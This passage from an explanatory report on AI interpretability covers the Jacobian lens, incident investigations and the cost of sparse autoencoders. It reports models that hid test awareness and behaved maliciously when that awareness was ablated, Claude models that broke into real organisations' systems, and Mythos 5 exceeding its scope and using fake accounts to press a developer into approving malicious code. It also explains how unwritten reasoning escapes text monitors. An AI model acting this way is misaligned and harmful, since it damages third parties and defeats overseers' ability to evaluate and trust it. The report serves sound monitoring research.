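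Ablation gave a broader picture. At each token, across a band of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions. They spared directions for words that the model was about to output, since removing those would have stopped it from giving its answer. The effects on Sonnet 4.5 varied by task:

- Two-step questions: accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the strongest ablation.
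- Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage: performance hardly changed.
- Translation, summarising and writing sonnets: performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.
- School maths problems: performance held up much better when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

The maths result helps explain why written reasoning is useful for monitoring. A model that writes down its intermediate steps has less need to hold them in its activations. If it can solve the problem without writing them down, a monitor that reads only the text will miss them.

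In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even though the model did not mention a test. Ablating the directions for these words could bring out malicious behaviour, which agrees with the steering results on Sonnet 4.5. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

### Objections and tests on open models

The lens is defined to select directions by their average effect on the model's words, so changing those directions is expected to change what the model reports. The effects on unspoken steps and the lack of effect on fluent Spanish are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

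A second objection concerns the name "global workspace", which comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes share information through a common store. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities between this theory and the findings on Claude. But the structure may be a by-product of the training task and the architecture, in which case calling it a workspace would add little. A model that learns to predict words needs directions for words in the layers near its output, and the residual stream could make the same directions convenient to use at earlier layers.

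The lens is useful even if the by-product objection is right, because the swaps work whatever the origin of the directions, and a monitor needs only directions that the model relies on. The objection matters more for future models, because different training might produce a different structure. Gurnee and colleagues found that training can change what appears in the lens. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Ablating the directions for these words largely reversed the improvement.

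Parts of the result recur in tests on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one open model. In *J-space, open models*, Elie applied the lens to several others and found the same broad division of layers into an early block, a long middle block and a short final one. Two different models scored about 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths on a similarity measure where 1 means identical geometry. Two separate fits of the lens to the same model scored about 0.997, so measurement error can't account for the difference between models.

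Elie also tested whether the middle layers hold information for longer than other layers, as a literal reading of the workspace idea would suggest. In texts of 128 tokens, a small change to a middle layer of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%. Changes to early layers had the longest-lasting effects, followed by changes to middle layers. This counts against the literal reading, although the experiment measured average effects, so a model might still hold specific concepts for a long time. Elie isn't an expert in the field and let an AI agent run the experiments almost autonomously, so the results need confirmation.

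The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the lens's average. A revised version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor results. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably in Anthropic's tests. The researchers have published an example on Qwen3.6-27B, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

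### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, affecting real people. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access.

These cases were found by searching text. After discovering the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Natural language autoencoders would be impractical for such a search, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of even one transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.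 The autoencoders are better suited to examining selected parts of a transcript after a search has found it.

A separate incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

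Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can't tell which by reading the models' outputs if the models recognise tests without saying so.

Measuring evaluation awareness in a newer model's activations would help but would not be enough, because the model might recognise the test and also have no tendency to misbehave. A better test would be to suppress its evaluation awareness and run the same task again. If misbehaviour rose much more than it did under a control direction of the same size, that would suggest the model had behaved well because it recognised the test. If it did not, the result would favour better training, but only if researchers could also show that the suppression had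 worked.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how such work has changed the agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

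Lindsey gives several reasons for the change:

- Anthropic needs to understand and catch misbehaviour in current models, both during training and after release.
- Models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more.
- Incident investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. The team contributed to the work on both sets of security incidents.
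- Alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team wants to predict how training will affect behaviour in new situations.

These reasons concern what Anthropic needs soon and don't show that full decomposition is impossible, but they imply that waiting for it would leave current models without adequate monitoring.

OpenAI and Google have disclosed related work on different kinds of monitoring. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That finding strengthens the case for inspecting activations, but it doesn't show that OpenAI does so routinely. Google's probes in Gemini read activations to detect a specified kind of misuse, not to give a general account of the model's reasoning.

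## What does the work cost at frontier scale, and who can do it?

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one sparse autoencoder for a small language model took about 24 hours on a single GPU. Google needed thousands of times more storage than an ordinary computer has to cover every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers then have to interpret millions of features. Only the developer of a leading closed model can do this work on it, because nobody else can record its activations.

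### Compute and storage

Lieberum and colleagues trained over 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma Scope, counting versions that differ only in sparsity separately. This took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They estimate that it also equaled about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they were studying.

They saved the activations to disk so that they could train many autoencoders on the same data. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer fill about 110 terabytes, and the whole project stored about 22,000 terabytes. Keeping activations for 10 to 100 days still typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

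Gemma Scope 2, which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, needed about five times as much storage, or around 110 petabytes. McDougall and colleagues trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total for it, about 37 times the number in the largest model they studied.

A dictionary for a single layer of a very large model costs far less, relative to the model. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to autoencoders for GPT-4 that used between roughly a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

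unexplained variance = 0.09 + 0.056 / C^0.084

C is the autoencoder's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. When C is one hundred-thousandth, the formula gives 24%. Using 100 times as much compute would lower this only to 19%, if the curve continues that far. Gao and colleagues caution that these runs stopped before the autoencoders converged, and that a larger dictionary reaches a low error more easily, so the curve is a poor guide to feature quality.

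Data handling also takes a lot of engineering. Researchers have to shuffle activations before training, because an autoencoder can otherwise learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. Anthropic's team already had 100 terabytes to shuffle when it was studying a one-layer model, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. In its first method, every machine read all the data, which eventually took days. The team had 18 members in 2024 and expected engineering to become one of the field's main bottlenecks.

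### How dictionaries grow with the model

Suppose a model has L layers and a residual stream of width d, and a sparse autoencoder has e features per dimension, so ed features in all. Its encoder and decoder each need one number for every pair of feature and dimension. Ignoring the constants, the parameter counts are:

- one autoencoder: 2ed²
- one autoencoder for each layer: 2eLd²
- a cross-layer transcoder with ed features per layer: ed² × (L + L(L + 1)/2)

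The last formula grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature needs a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one. With 32 features per dimension, the formulas give:

| | GPT-2 small | A 100-layer model of width 16,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 24,576 | 512,000 | × 21 |
| Parameters in one autoencoder | 38 million | 16 billion | × 434 |
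| Parameters in autoencoders for all layers | 453 million | 1.6 trillion | × 3,600 |
| Parameters in a cross-layer transcoder | 1.7 billion | 42 trillion | × 25,000 |

A standard transformer has about 12Ld² parameters in its layers, which is 307 billion for the larger model. Autoencoders for all layers therefore have e/6 times as many parameters as the layers themselves, whatever the model's size. With e = 32 features per dimension, that is 5.3 times as many for both models in the table.

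The ratio of dictionary parameters to model parameters rises when researchers use more features per dimension. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. A dictionary that size would need 1.1 trillion parameters for one layer of width 16,000. Dictionaries for all 100 layers would have about 350 times as many parameters as the model itself.

Cross-layer transcoders become less practical as models grow, even at a fixed number of features per dimension. At two bytes per parameter, the one in the table would occupy 84 terabytes, enough to fill more than 1,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each before training began. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They reduced the computation by processing only the active features, and they started from dictionaries already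 trained for single layers, but neither step reduces the number of parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of modest cross-layer transcoders for open models:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Time on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU | 210 hours | 3,844 hours |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, these would cost about $600 and $11,500. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 6 times as many features as the larger of the two and about 5.3 times as much training data. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, its transcoder would have taken around 120,000 GPU-hours, or $370,000. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's dimensions, so the real figure could be quite different.

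Sparser dictionaries might make this work less expensive. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) restricted each feature to writing to only 7 of the residual stream's dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B. The decoder needed 293 times fewer learned values than an ordinary one and kept 84% of the loss recovered. Loss recovered tends to overstate autoencoder quality, so the actual reduction in quality may be larger.

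### Reusing a dictionary on another version of the model

Companies update their models often, so the total cost depends on how long an autoencoder's dictionary remains valid. The best evidence concerns fine-tuning. Lieberum and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version. These raised the model's loss almost as little as autoencoders trained on the chat version did.

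The reconstructions left more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. If so, a reused dictionary would lack those new features, and some of them could matter for safety even though they hardly affect the average loss.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google started from the base-model autoencoders and trained them further on conversations, using answers that the chat models had written. This made training converge faster and made the base-model and chat-model features easier to compare.

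A model trained from scratch needs a new dictionary. If its residual stream has a different width, the old dictionary can't be applied to its activations. Even at the same width, the new model starts from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect a direction to mean the same thing in both models. Separately trained models can learn similar features, as Bricken and colleagues found in one-layer models, but matching those features still requires a dictionary for the new model. A company that builds each version by further training the last one might avoid most of this work, but outsiders often can't tell whether two versions are related in this way.

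### Reading graphs and labelling features

Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand an attribution graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

Researchers spend the hours reading the texts that activate each feature, grouping similar features and testing the result. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to automate part of this. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, and it does not claim that the method works on larger models or long reasoning.

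People can't label whole dictionaries by hand either. At five minutes per feature, labeling the 30 million features in Gemma Scope would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work for one person. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual alternative, in which language models write the labels and test them on new passages.

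Rare features are a problem because a text sample may contain few or no examples of them. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. In a dictionary with 16,000 features, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. The sample's passages were shorter than those used to train the autoencoder, which was part of the problem. With passages of the original length, only 5% of the larger dictionary's features were never active.

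A larger dictionary needs more text as well as more labels. Anthropic used 100 million tokens to find examples for its features, and had to divide the search among many machines. Automated labelling also takes time. When McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the website Neuronpedia expected to need five more weeks to finish the feature labels and data uploads.

### AI agents that run the experiments

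Descriptions of features based only on example texts can be wrong in ways the examples don't reveal. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they labelled Haiku's addition features themselves. They thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5 because of the text that followed it, but it responded to the inputs, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They discovered such mistakes because they could test each feature on every addition problem in a fixed range. No such complete test exists for features related to refusing requests, so they expected to make more mistakes there.

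A language model that reads the same examples could make the same mistakes. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can in principle do better, because they run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Detection accuracy was 95%, and 73% of the repairable damage was repaired in simulation, so agents can now do much of the routine labelling, at least for strong activations.

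How thoroughly the agents are checked depends on the task. In both labelling methods, a second language model makes predictions, which are scored against activations recorded in the network. Any mistakes this model shares with the describer would therefore still lower the score, unless the test passages contain too few near misses to reveal them.

Human ratings provide a further, limited check. Lieberum and colleagues cite a study in which people and language models both assessed features from three autoencoder designs. Neither the human nor the model assessments differed much between designs, but this doesn't show that people and models would agree on which individual features are interpretable.

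An AI agent's audits are harder to check than its labels. In the hidden-goal audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could score the agent because they had planted the goal. When an agent reports a hidden goal in a newly trained model, nobody knows the answer in advance, so someone must test the claim by other means, such as steering or searching the training data. Agents therefore save less human time on audits than on labelling. A report that finds nothing is even harder to check, because the agent might have missed the problem.

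### Why outsiders depend on developers' reports

Anyone with one or two GPUs can train probes, patch activations or study neurons in a small open model. There is now help with the more expensive methods too. Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and an EleutherAI training library for people with few GPUs.

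Resources limit outside work even on models well below frontier scale. A team at Alibaba (He et al.) trained its Qwen3 dictionaries on 14 GPUs, covering every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

Outside researchers can't record a closed model's activations, however many GPUs they have, because that requires the model's weights, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep those of their leading models private. Gao and colleagues published a viewer for the features of their GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders can judge whether those features look meaningful. But they can't run new text through GPT-4 and see which features respond, or suppress a feature to test its effect.

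The findings about Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, Haiku's rhymes and evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 therefore all rest on reports by the company that built the models. Many of these reports include failures and detailed methods, which makes them more credible. Outsiders can also repeat a method on an open model, as they have with attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens. Success supports the method but can't confirm a particular claim about Claude. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't draw their own sample.

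### What trillion-parameter open models change

Very large open models remove the access problem for anyone who can afford to run them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about 1 trillion parameters that preceded Kimi K3. Goodfire wanted to record activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken 347 days at 100 tokens per second.

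Goodfire instead adapted software that companies use to serve models to customers, and ran the model only on existing text, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. A group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such groups finished in six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or around $1,400 at the price assumed above. The activations took up 33 terabytes.

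Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as it was generated. The post gives examples but no reconstruction error or comparison with prompting, so it shows that the method is feasible at this size but not how much of the model it explains. It also covers only one layer, and recording 60 layers the same way would take about 2 petabytes of storage.

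Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 GPUs that hold 80 gigabytes each. A well-funded company or a national computing centre can manage that, but most university groups can't. Researchers with enough hardware can now test a method on a frontier-size model without needing the developer's permission, and Goodfire has already run its reward-hacking probes on Kimi K3.

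Outsiders with a model's open weights still have less to work with than its developer. Anthropic was able to trace the Russian replies of an early Opus 4.6 to faulty training examples because it had the training data. Developers of open models often publish the weights without the data. Kimi K3 was also trained differently from Claude, GPT and Gemini, so a safety-relevant finding in one of those models may have no counterpart in Kimi K3. To check such a finding, outside researchers would need permission to record and change the closed model's activations, for example through the developer's servers.
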